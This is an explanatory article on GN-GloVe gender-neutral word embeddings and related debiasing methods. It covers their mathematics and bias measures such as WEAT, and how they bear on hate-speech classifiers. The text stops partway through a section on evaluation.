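# Gender-neutral GloVe embeddings (GN-GloVe) and the fairness of classifiers built on debiased word vectors

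## Word vectors, the gender direction and how a classifier uses them

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text by recording which other words occur nearby, so words that appear near similar words end up with similar numbers. GloVe, word2vec and fastText produce static embeddings, which means each word has the same vector in every sentence. A program that sorts text into categories, such as a filter for abusive comments, can take these vectors as input.

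Because people wrote the text, the vectors pick up their stereotypes along with the meanings of words. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy, GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to gather gender information in one coordinate of each vector and push the other coordinates towards neutrality. The practical question is whether changing the input vectors changes whose harmless comments a classifier removes and whose harassers it lets through. No one seems to have published a test of GN-GloVe in a hate-speech or toxicity classifier, so the evidence on this question comes from vectors debiased in other ways.

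### From counts to vectors

GloVe training starts by moving a window of, say, ten words across the text and counting how often each word occurs near each other word. The count $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in the context of word $i$, and $X_i$ is the sum of these counts over all context words. Then $P_{ij} = X_{ij}/X_i$ is the probability that a word from the context of $i$ is $j$.

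Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, explain the method with two words that share some contexts and differ in others, "ice" and "steam". These are their figures from a corpus of six billion words:

| Context word $k$ | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability near "ice" | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| Probability near "steam" | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
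| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

"Water" is common near both words and "fashion" is rare near both, and in each case the ratio comes out close to one. The ratio moves far from one only for "solid" and "gas", the words that tell ice and steam apart. So the ratios carry the difference in meaning, and Pennington and colleagues looked for vectors whose differences would reproduce them. They gave each word two vectors, $w$ for its role as the centre word and $\tilde w$ for its role as a context word, and asked that

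$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot \tilde w_k = \log\frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}.$$

The dot on the left is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up. The condition holds if $w_i\cdot\tilde w_k = \log X_{ik} - \log X_i$. The last term does not depend on the context word, so a single adjustable number per word, the bias $b_i$, can absorb it, and a matching $\tilde b_k$ for the context word keeps the two roles symmetrical. No set of vectors satisfies this for every pair at once, so training looks for the best fit, by making the following sum as small as possible:

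$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. The bracket contains the error for one pair of words, which is the vectors' prediction minus the logarithm of the actual count. If two words co-occur 100 times, the target is $\log 100\approx 4.6$, and a prediction of 4.1 adds 0.25 to the sum. The function $f$ weights each error. It equals $(X_{ij}/100)^{3/4}$ for counts under 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more, so a pair seen once has a weight of about 0.03 and a pair seen ten times about 0.18. These low weights keep rare pairs, which are noisy, from dominating the sum. Pairs that never co-occur make up 75 to 95% of the table. They have weight zero and are left out, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. After training, the usual implementation adds each word's two vectors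 together to get the word vector that other programs use.

GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear near similar words, because it fits them to similar co-occurrence counts. It captures gender associations from the same counts. For example, the dot product of the difference between the "he" and "she" vectors with the context vector of "football" is trained to match the logarithm of how many times more often "football" appears near "he" than near "she", up to a constant shared by all context words. Because the objective uses only these counts, it has no term to separate "father", which is associated with "he" by meaning, from "football", which is associated with "he" by custom.

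### The gender direction

The standard measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Many programs first scale every vector to length 1, and then the cosine is simply the dot product.

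Directions in the space can also carry meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", which is why vector arithmetic can solve analogy puzzles. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used this regularity to find a direction for gender. They worked with word2vec vectors of 300 numbers each, learned from Google News articles. A single pair such as "man" and "woman" is unreliable because words have other uses; "man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb. So they took the differences within ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and found the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among them, called the gender direction, $g$. The dot product of a word's vector with $g$ measures how far the word leans to the female or the male side.

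Some words, such as "mother", should lean toward one gender, so Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the vocabulary into words with a gender in their definition ("brother", "waitress") and all the others, which count as gender-neutral even when they carry a stereotype ("nurse", "shoes"). Zhao and colleagues make the same division and call the two groups gender-definition words and gender-neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gendered words from dictionary definitions and trained a simple classifier to find more, which gave 6,449 among the three million entries of the full Google News set. They concede that the choice is partly subjective. "Rabbi" and "beard" are hard cases, and "nursing" is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding.

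The researchers used the gender direction to list the occupations at either end. "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper", "philosopher" and "captain" were furthest towards "he". Crowd workers in the United States rated the same occupations for gender stereotype, and their ratings correlated moderately with the occupations' positions along the direction (a rank correlation of 0.51). GloVe vectors trained on web pages ordered the occupations in nearly the same way as the word2vec vectors trained on news, with a correlation of 0.81. The researchers also automatically generated pairs of words that relate to each other as "she" relates to "he". Of the top 150 pairs, a majority of raters found 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

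Word vectors learned from text associate "nurse" with women, even though the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". People mention what they find unusual and leave out the rest, so counting these phrases alone would wrongly suggest that most nurses are male. The vectors avoid this error, at least in this case, because they reflect all the words that appear near "nurse".

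Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a second, less visible effect, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", though none of the three words is gendered by definition. To estimate how much of such a similarity comes from gender, they removed the part along $g$ from both vectors and measured how far the similarity dropped. For "receptionist" and "softball", it dropped by 67%. Gender can therefore affect the distances among neutral words, and a method based only on each word's distance from "he" and "she" may miss some of this effect.

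### Hard and soft debiasing

Their best-known remedy, now called hard debiasing, works on vectors that have already been trained and has three steps. The first is to find the gender direction $g$, as above, and scale all vectors to length 1.

The second step, neutralizing, applies to every gender-neutral word. It subtracts the part of the vector that lies along $g$ and scales what is left back to length 1:

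$$w \leftarrow \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}.$$

The third step, equalizing, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Such words often differ in more than gender; in the Google News vectors "babysit" was much closer to the grandmother. Equalizing gives both words the same content outside the gender direction and sets them at equal distances on either side of neutral. If $\mu$ is the average of the two vectors, $\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g$ is that average without its gender part, and $w_g = (w\cdot g)\,g$ and $\mu_g = (\mu\cdot g)\,g$ are the gender parts, then each word of the pair becomes

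$$w\leftarrow \nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{\|w_g-\mu_g\|}.$$

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. The first number measures gender, with female positive, and the vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "nurse", (0.6, 0.8) for "female" and (0.1, 0.995) for "male". Both "female" and "male" are on the female side, as they were in the real vectors. "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.96 to "female" and 0.68 to "male". Neutralizing turns "nurse" into (0, 1). Equalizing turns "female" into (0.44, 0.90) and "male" into (−0.44, 0.90), so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.90 to each. The two gendered words remain distinct, as they should.

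On the Google News vectors, hard debiasing cut the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 from 19% to 6%. For the analogy "he" is to "doctor" as "she" is to what, the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. These results are good evidence that the method changes the geometry as intended. Bolukbasi and colleagues also wrote that the new vectors "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias", but analogies and similarity scores are rather weak evidence for that claim. The method also depends on the list of words to neutralize, so a misclassified word is either neutralized when it shouldn't be or left alone when it should be neutralized. This was one of the criticisms that led to GN-GloVe. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (Cheng, Kim and Liu, 2022) still built on the method to try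 to remove gender, racial and religious bias together.

Soft debiasing, from the same 2016 paper, applies one linear transformation to the whole space. The transformation is chosen to keep the dot products between all words close to their original values while shrinking the gender component of the neutral words. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how much weight the second aim gets, and a very large $\lambda$ brings back the neutralizing step. At the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.2$, soft debiasing removed less stereotyping than hard debiasing.

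Both methods modify existing vectors. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) classify hard debiasing as a method that needs no retraining and GN-GloVe as one that does. Someone who has only the downloaded vectors, not the text they were trained on, can therefore use only the first kind.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most common bias score for word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words under time pressure, and they respond faster when two categories assigned to the same key seem to them to belong together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced WEAT in their 2017 paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity.

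The test needs two sets of target words of equal size, $X$ and $Y$, for instance career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, for instance male and female terms. For a single word $w$, the association score is its mean similarity to the first attribute set less its mean similarity to the second:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

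The effect size compares the two target sets on this score, in units of its standard deviation over all target words:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average scores of the words in $X$ and in $Y$, and $\sigma$ is that standard deviation.

A $d$ of zero means no difference, and the maximum is about 2. To assess significance, the test divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and finds how often the difference is larger than in the real division. Because the difference is divided by a standard deviation, $d$ measures how cleanly the two sets separate, and small but consistent differences in cosine can still produce a large $d$.

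Caliskan and colleagues used pretrained GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion words of web text. Male and female first names differed in their association with career and family words, with an effect size of $d=1.81$. The effect size was 1.06 for mathematics versus the arts and 1.24 for science versus the arts, and in both tests the arts were more closely associated with female words. Each word set in the three tests had only eight words.

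They also found that, across 50 occupations, the female association of the occupation's vector correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers in that job who were women in the United States in 2015. The association is therefore both a stereotype and a fairly accurate labour statistic, and the vector does not separate the two. A 2016 draft of the work, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan), concluded that one can recognise prejudice only by its harmful consequences, and so cannot remove it by algorithm alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues granted that the associations might be useful statistics in special cases but recommended erring on the side of neutrality. If the draft is right, a bias score computed from vectors cannot show whether an association is prejudiced, and one has to examine the effects of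 using the vectors.

WEAT has also helped to show where the associations come from. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) defined a document's contribution as the WEAT effect size of vectors trained on the whole corpus minus the effect size after training without that document. Retraining GloVe once per document would take far too long, so they approximated the change by holding the context vectors and bias terms fixed and calculating how each test word's vector would shift. On a Wikipedia corpus and two decades of *New York Times* articles, the approximation predicted the effect of removing documents very accurately. Removing certain articles lowers the measured bias, so the link from text to vector is causal.

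### How a classifier uses the vectors

A text classifier looks up the vector of each word in a comment and computes its verdict from those numbers. The crudest way is to average them all. The network of Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, keeps some of the word order, and it matters here because hate-speech researchers later adopted it. It lays the vectors of a sentence end to end. A filter, which is a list of adjustable weights, passes over windows of three, four or five words and produces one number for each window,

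$$c_i=f(m\cdot x_{i:i+h-1}+b),$$

where $x_{i:i+h-1}$ stands for the vectors of the $h$ words in the window, $m$ for the weights of the filter, $b$ for a constant and $f$ for a fixed non-linear function. Only the highest number survives, so each filter reports how strongly its favourite pattern occurs anywhere in the sentence. Kim used 100 filters for each window size. A last layer turns the 300 results into probabilities for the possible labels. In training, the network compares its verdicts with labels that people have assigned, and adjusts its weights to reduce the errors.

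The word vectors can also be either frozen or trained. If they are frozen, training changes only the filters and the last layer. Kim calls frozen vectors "static", which has a different meaning here than in "static embedding". Trainable vectors are treated as additional weights that may change at every training step. On movie reviews, Kim's network reached 81.0% accuracy with frozen word2vec vectors, 81.5% with trainable ones, and 76.1% when the vectors started from random numbers. On customer reviews, frozen vectors did slightly better than trainable ones, at 84.7% against 84.3%. Starting with good vectors therefore affects accuracy much more than training them further.

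The choice between frozen and trainable vectors may matter more for debiasing. In Kim's word2vec vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", because the two words fit the same sentences. After training on sentiment labels, it was "terrible". Training on labels can therefore change how words are arranged in the vector space, and a classifier's usual training objective has no term that keeps a neutralized word at right angles to the gender direction. If a word is associated with gender in the labelled comments, training can restore that association in the vectors.

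Freezing the vectors prevents that, but the classifier can still learn a gender bias from its training data. Hard debiasing deliberately keeps the vectors of "woman" and "man" different, so a filter can still respond to one and not the other. If "woman" occurs more often in the abusive training comments than in the harmless ones, the network can learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse, no matter how neutral the vector of "nurse" has become.

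Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, fed frozen vectors into Kim's network to detect hate speech. They distinguish intrinsic metrics, such as WEAT, which use only the vectors, from extrinsic metrics, which compare a finished system's errors across groups. In hate-speech detection, false positives censor harmless posts and false negatives leave abusive ones up, so both do harm. Work on debiasing vectors relies on the hypothesis that better intrinsic scores lead to fairer decisions, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research that had confirmed it.

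### Static vectors in 2025 and 2026

Most current language systems use transformers, large networks that compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. Static vectors are still used where speed, memory or transparency matters more than a small gain in accuracy. *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models* (2026) rates them as the most efficient option but generally lower in quality than transformers, and *SwiftEmbed* (2025) uses static lookup for real-time applications.

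Many newer static vectors come from transformers rather than co-occurrence counts. According to *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), Model2Vec passes a whole vocabulary through a transformer and compresses the output into one fixed vector per entry, which makes it run 500 times faster. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) extracts vectors from transformers for use within and across languages, and *StaRSE* (2026) presents a static encoder for Russian sentences. Such vectors presumably inherit associations from the parent transformer, but findings about debiased GloVe or word2vec may not apply to them.

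In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released GloVe vectors trained on newer text, one set on 11.9 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire and another on 220 billion words of web pages, books and Reddit posts. They see continuing uses for static vectors in low-resource settings, computationally efficient models and interpretability research. The new vocabulary includes "covid" and "chatgpt", as well as "nonbinary", "transwoman", "girlboss" and "mansplains", which a debiasing word list from 2016 is unlikely to include. Carlson and colleagues compared the new vectors with the 2014 ones on vocabulary, analogies, word similarity and named-entity recognition, and found that the new vectors were better at recognizing names in recent news. They did not test for gender bias or any other social bias. Nearly a third of the larger corpus came from Reddit, and whether the vectors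 trained on that corpus are more or less biased than the old ones is an open question that a few WEAT tests would begin to answer.

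## How GN-GloVe is trained

Zhao and colleagues had two objections to hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe is their attempt to meet both.

One objection is that mistakes by the classifier that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to find gendered words carry over into the vectors. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) point out in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that a stereotyped word keeps its stereotype if the classifier takes it for a gendered one. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, give "blondes" as a word that the classifier wrongly counted as gendered. They explain that the classifier learns from vectors that already contain stereotypes, so it can mistake a strongly stereotyped word for one that is gendered by definition.

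The other objection to hard debiasing is that it removes information some people need. Zhao and colleagues name medicine and social science as fields where gender matters, and cite a survey study of gender and prescription opioids. A researcher who analyses medical records may want to know that a complaint is more common among women, even though the word for it is not female by definition. GN-GloVe therefore moves gender information to a known part of the vector during training, where users can keep or remove it.

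### Dividing the vectors and the vocabulary

Each GN-GloVe vector has two parts,

$$w=[\,w^{(a)};\,w^{(g)}\,],$$

where $w^{(g)}$ is reserved for gender and $w^{(a)}$ is meant to be neutral. The method allows any number $k$ of gender coordinates, but Zhao and colleagues set $k=1$. A vector of 300 numbers then has 299 in the neutral part and one gender coordinate.

GN-GloVe divides the vocabulary into three sets: male-definition words $\Omega_M$, female-definition words $\Omega_F$ and gender-neutral words $\Omega_N$. The division follows the definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. "Waiter" belongs to the first set, "waitress" to the second, and "nurse" and "table" to the third. Kaneko and Bollegala, who reused the male and female lists, count 223 words in each.

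GN-GloVe's loss function requires the set of neutral words, $\Omega_N$, to be specified in advance. A dictionary is used instead of a classifier to choose these words, and its mistakes can carry over into the vectors just as a classifier's can. Zhao and colleagues' claim that GN-GloVe identifies the neutral words while it learns the vectors, and so needs no separate classifier, therefore seems overstated.

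The dictionary is probably still the better source. An, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*, searched the definitions in an Oxford dictionary for gendered words such as "woman" or "he". They found them in the definitions of 327 of 379 gender-specific words, but only one of 40 stereotyped occupations. A rule based on such definitions would rarely count a stereotyped word as gendered by definition, but it would miss about one gendered word in seven. WordNet may do somewhat worse or better. Kumar and colleagues note that a few of its definitions are biased, such as the one for "vest", and their method counts a word as gendered only if WordNet and the Oxford dictionary agree.

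### The loss function

Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$J = J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E .$$

$J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe loss, which fits dot products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. It applies to the whole vector, including the gender coordinate. $J_D$ pushes the gender coordinates of male and female words apart, and $J_E$ pushes the neutral parts of gender-neutral words away from any gender leaning. The numbers $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_e$ set the weight of the two additions. They affect the word sets differently:

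| Word set | Gender coordinate $w^{(g)}$ | Neutral part $w^{(a)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Male-definition ("he") | $J_G$ and $J_D$, towards one end | $J_G$ only |
| Female-definition ("she") | $J_G$ and $J_D$, towards the other end | $J_G$ only |
| Gender-neutral ("nurse") | $J_G$ only | $J_G$ and $J_E$, towards no gender leaning |

No term in the loss makes the gender coordinate of "nurse" neutral. If "nurse" occurs mostly near female words, minimizing $J_G$ can give it a female value in that coordinate, so the neutral part doesn't need to represent the association. Joint training can therefore move a stereotype into the gender coordinate as well as shrink it. The coordinate ends up encoding both the gender that is part of the definition of "waitress" and the stereotype associated with "nurse".

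The table also shows that no extra term acts on the neutral parts of gendered words, so "he" and "she" may differ there in any way that helps fit the counts.

### Pushing male and female words apart

Zhao and colleagues tried two versions of $J_D$. The default, called L1, adds up the gender coordinates of all male words, does the same for all female words, and takes the distance between the two totals with a minus sign:

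$$J_D^{L1}=-\Bigl\|\sum_{w\in\Omega_M}w^{(g)}-\sum_{w\in\Omega_F}w^{(g)}\Bigr\|_1 .$$

With a single gender coordinate, the double bars mean the absolute value. Because of the minus sign, a larger distance gives a lower loss.

The L2 version sets a target for each word instead, $\beta_1=1$ for male words and $\beta_2=-1$ for female words, and adds up the squared distances from the targets:

$$J_D^{L2}=\sum_{w\in\Omega_M}\|\beta_1e-w^{(g)}\|_2^2+\sum_{w\in\Omega_F}\|\beta_2e-w^{(g)}\|_2^2 .$$

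Here $e$ is a list of ones, as long as the gender part, so with one coordinate it is just the number 1.

Take a made-up vocabulary with four gendered words, whose gender coordinates are 0.9 for "he", 0.7 for "man", −0.8 for "she" and −0.6 for "woman". The male total is 1.6 and the female total is −1.4. They are 3.0 apart, so the L1 term is −3.0. The L2 term is

$$(1-0.9)^2+(1-0.7)^2+(-1+0.8)^2+(-1+0.6)^2=0.30 .$$

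The two versions also push the words differently. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. L1 pushes all four words equally hard, the male ones upwards and the female ones downwards, however far out they already are. L2 pushes each word in proportion to its remaining distance from its target, so it pushes "woman", which is 0.4 away, four times as hard as "he", which is 0.1 away. L2 also fixes male words at the positive end, whereas under L1 the end that becomes male depends on where the totals happen to lie early in training.

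Two later papers, one by Kaneko and Bollegala and one by Kumar and colleagues, incorrectly describe this term as maximizing a squared distance between the male and female parts. L1 uses an unsquared distance, and L2 minimizes squared distances to fixed targets.

### Why the values need a limit

During training, Zhao and colleagues kept every number in the vectors between −1 and 1. The only reason they give is "numerical difficulty", which arises because the L1 term has no lower limit. If the four gender coordinates in the example were ten times as large, the term would fall from −3.0 to −30.

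The GloVe loss doesn't stop the L1 term from falling without limit either. $J_D$ as written applies only to each word's centre vector, not to its context vector. Multiplying the gender coordinate of every centre vector by ten and dividing that of every context vector by ten leaves all the dot products the same, so $J_G$ does not change. $J_E$ does not involve the gender coordinate. The total loss can therefore fall indefinitely, and the problem has no solution without a limit on the gender coordinate. With the limit, and 223 words on each side, the L1 term can go no lower than −446. The L2 version does not have this problem, because overshooting a target raises the loss.

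The limit also restricts how much gender information one coordinate can hold. Its contribution to the predicted logarithm of a count is the word's coordinate times the context word's. If "he" is at 1, "she" at −1 and a context word at 1, the contributions are 1 and −1, and their difference of 2 corresponds to a ratio of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If a context word is more than 7.4 times as frequent near "he" as near "she", after adjusting for how common the two pronouns are overall, the gender coordinate cannot account for the whole difference. The rest must come from the neutral parts of "he" and "she", or the fit gets worse. More gender coordinates would allow a larger difference, but Zhao and colleagues report results only for one.

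### Keeping neutral words neutral

To penalize gender in the neutral part, the method needs a gender direction there. It takes a set $\Omega'$ of word pairs, such as "he" and "she", and averages their differences:

$$v_g=\frac{1}{|\Omega'|}\sum_{(w_m,w_f)\in\Omega'}\bigl(w_m^{(a)}-w_f^{(a)}\bigr).$$

The penalty is the squared dot product of this direction with the neutral part of each gender-neutral word:

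$$J_E=\sum_{w\in\Omega_N}\bigl(v_g\cdot w^{(a)}\bigr)^2 .$$

It is zero when the word lies at right angles to $v_g$, and it grows equally for a male and a female leaning.

Suppose the neutral part has only two numbers, the gender direction is (0.3, 0.1) and "nurse" is at (−0.4, 0.5). The dot product is $-0.12+0.05=-0.07$. The minus sign means a female leaning, since $v_g$ points from female to male, and the penalty is $0.07^2=0.0049$. Its gradient is

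$$2\times(-0.07)\times(0.3,\;0.1)=(-0.042,\;-0.014),$$

so gradient descent adds a small multiple of (0.042, 0.014) to "nurse". The word moves in the male direction, towards neutral.

With the paper's weight of 0.8 and a step size of 1, chosen to make the change easy to see, "nurse" moves to (−0.366, 0.511). The dot product shrinks to −0.059 and the penalty to 0.0035. Training on the penalty alone would eventually move the word to (−0.19, 0.57), where the dot product is zero. The neutralizing step of hard debiasing gives the same vector before rescaling its length. In GN-GloVe, the GloVe loss acts at the same time and may pull the word back, so the gender component shrinks but may not disappear. The penalty also covers only one direction in the neutral part, so it doesn't remove gender information along other directions.

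Zhao and colleagues estimate $v_g$ at the start of each epoch (one pass through the co-occurrence counts) and keep it fixed until the next. They do this to save computation, but it also affects the resulting vectors. If $v_g$ changed at every step, training could lower the penalty by moving the neutral parts of "he" and "she" closer together, which shortens $v_g$. With $v_g$ fixed, the penalty can only move the neutral words, so the neutral parts of "he" and "she" stay as far apart as fitting the counts requires.

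The penalty also depends on the length of $v_g$, which the formula does not scale to 1. If $v_g$ were half as long, the penalty for the same leaning would be a quarter as large. At the start of training, all the vectors are random, so $v_g$ contains no information about gender and the penalty does not act along a meaningful direction in the first epoch.

### Settings and released vectors

Zhao and colleagues trained on a 2017 copy of the English Wikipedia, with GloVe's default settings for everything GloVe and GN-GloVe share. They set both $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_e$ to 0.8 and found in preliminary tests that the exact values made little difference. Each finished vector is the sum of two vectors, so its entries, including the gender coordinate, can lie between −2 and 2.

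Zhao, Zhou and colleagues provide the training script, the seed words and the finished vectors for 322,636 entries in the method's public repository, *gn_glove*. The repository also includes plain GloVe vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text, so the two sets can be compared without a difference in training data. In January 2019 they added a smaller set of 142,527 entries, trained on a text collection they describe only as "1-billion training data".

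According to a note in the repository, the released vectors are case-sensitive, so "Nurse" and "nurse" have separate vectors. Many text classifiers convert comments to lower case first. With these vectors, such a classifier would miss the vectors of names such as "Mary" and use only the lower-case vector of every other word. Anyone who retrains with capitals should also check that the seed lists include capitalized forms, because "she" does not cover "She" at the start of a sentence.

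### Keeping or dropping the gender coordinate

After training, a user can keep the full vectors, which include the gender coordinate, or delete that coordinate and keep only $w^{(a)}$. Hargrave, in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embeddings using Explicit Gender Free Corpus*, places the coordinate last in the vector, so deleting it takes one line of code. Sun and colleagues consider GN-GloVe more flexible than hard debiasing because it lets users choose whether to keep the gender coordinate.

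Whether to keep the gender coordinate depends on the task. The medical researcher would keep it. For a program that filters job applications, one of the uses that worry Zhao and colleagues, dropping it is the obvious starting point. In one paper, An and colleagues left the coordinate out when they measured bias with WEAT but kept it when they used the vectors in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Results for "GN-GloVe" may therefore concern either set of vectors, and a good bias score for $w^{(a)}$ does not apply to a system that uses the full vector.

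An abusive-comment filter that uses the full vector risks relying on gender, because the same coordinate holds gender information for every word and the classifier can learn to use it by changing a single weight. Dropping that coordinate removes this shortcut, but the neutral parts of "woman" and "man" can still differ enough for a classifier to tell the two words apart.

### What the seed words decide

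The word lists determine which words $J_D$ pushes apart, which pairs define the gender direction, and which words $J_E$ neutralizes. If "nurse" were on the female list by mistake, training would push its gender coordinate towards the female end and apply no penalty to its neutral part. If "waitress" were missing from the female list and counted as neutral, $J_E$ would penalize a gender leaning that is part of its meaning.

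Another problem is that the words in a pair can differ in more than gender. When Hargrave combined the lists of Bolukbasi and colleagues with those of Zhao and colleagues for another debiasing method, he dropped several pairs as inexact, including "fella" and "lady", "priest" and "nun", and "beard" and "toque". A priest and a nun have different roles in a church, so their difference would add some religious meaning to the gender direction. Averaging over many pairs reduces such errors. Hargrave also removed animals and most rare words, leaving 77 pairs.

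The best evidence on how much the choice of words matters comes from a related method. An and colleagues trained GloVe with losses based on dictionary definitions, starting from one pair of words and finding the rest automatically. They measured how strongly male and female names were associated with career and family, and plain GloVe had a WEAT effect size of 1.74. Starting from "she" and "he" reduced it to 1.25, but "mother" and "father" only reduced it to 1.71, and "woman" and "man" to 1.69. They suspect that broad definitions explain the smaller reductions, since "man" can also mean a human being of either sex. GN-GloVe should be less sensitive to the choice because it uses long lists and averages over many pairs. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test it with different lists, and An and colleagues point out that writing such lists always involves subjective decisions.

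### The cost of retraining

Kaneko and Bollegala count the need for retraining as a drawback of GN-GloVe, as do Kumar and colleagues. Shin, Song and colleagues write in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) that learning new vectors from a large body of text "can be difficult and expensive", but they give no figures. To train their plain GloVe vectors, for example, An and colleagues made 100 passes over Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 400,000 words.

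A company or a university department can easily train GN-GloVe once, but having to repeat the training is a greater burden. Correcting a word list requires another training run, whereas hard debiasing only requires repeating a quick calculation on finished vectors. Many researchers avoid retraining by downloading the released vectors, as Kaneko and Bollegala did, but then they have to accept the seed lists of 2018 and the vocabulary of Wikipedia, which is a poor source of the slang and insults that a comment filter has to recognize.

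### Binary gender and other languages

GN-GloVe represents gender as a line with a male and a female end. A word such as "nonbinary" concerns gender without being male or female, so it can only go in the neutral set, where the same penalty applies to it as to "table". Zhao and colleagues name gender beyond the binary as a subject for future work. Adding gender coordinates alone would not solve this, because both versions of $J_D$ use only two groups of words.

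They also state that the method can work in any language if someone supplies a list of gendered seed words. Their experiments were all in English, and Sun and colleagues doubt that the claim holds for languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, the word for "table", *mesa*, is feminine and takes the same article as the word for "woman", so the counts associate it with female words for a reason unrelated to stereotypes. Most occupation names have a masculine and a feminine form, such as *enfermero* and *enfermera* for "nurse", so few would qualify as neutral. A single gender direction would probably mix grammar with meaning. Kumar and colleagues, who limit their method to languages without grammatical gender, refer to a 2019 study of Spanish and French by Zhou and colleagues that defined separate directions for grammar and meaning.

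The need to retrain GN-GloVe makes tests in other languages less likely, even in languages without grammatical gender. Shin and colleagues compared several debiasing methods on fastText vectors for Spanish and for Korean, which has no grammatical gender, but they report GN-GloVe results only for English.

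## What GN-GloVe changes, in the vectors and in language tasks

Zhao and colleagues compared GN-GloVe with plain GloVe and with Hard-GloVe, their name for GloVe vectors after hard debiasing. All three sets of vectors come from the same Wikipedia text.

### Occupations along the he–she direction

On the gender coordinate, "waiter" and "waitress" are far apart, as the training objective requires. "Doctor" and "housekeeper" also fall on opposite sides, though neither word is gendered by definition, so the coordinate stores stereotypes as well as definitions. In the neutral part, the occupation titles on Bolukbasi and colleagues' list are closer to perpendicular to the gender direction than in plain GloVe.

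Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the occupation vectors extend along the difference between "he" and "she". The average was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe (35% lower) and 0.019 for Hard-GloVe (76% lower). Hard-GloVe has an advantage on this measure because hard debiasing removes the gender part of neutral words outright. Its average is still above zero, probably because its gender direction does not come from "he" and "she" alone. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) reports the same order in a similar projection test, with Hard-GloVe the least biased and GN-GloVe more biased than the method proposed in that paper.

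Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the 0.052 figure includes the gender coordinate. If it does, the figure for the neutral part alone would probably be lower.

Kumar and colleagues ranked the words closest to "nurse" in each set of vectors. "Woman" was 25th in plain GloVe, 144th in Hard-GloVe and 237th in GN-GloVe, and "mother" was 27th, 71st and 127th. "Midwife" stayed near the top of the list, as it should, but "housekeeper" also barely moved, from 29th in plain GloVe to 28th in GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe's training moved "nurse" away from words that are female by definition but left it just as close to another stereotypically female job.

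### Telling definitions from stereotypes

Vectors with no gender information would have a projection of zero, but they would be useless for tasks that require knowing that a waitress is a woman. Zhao and colleagues therefore made a second test, SemBias, which checks whether the vectors still represent gender where it is part of a word's meaning.

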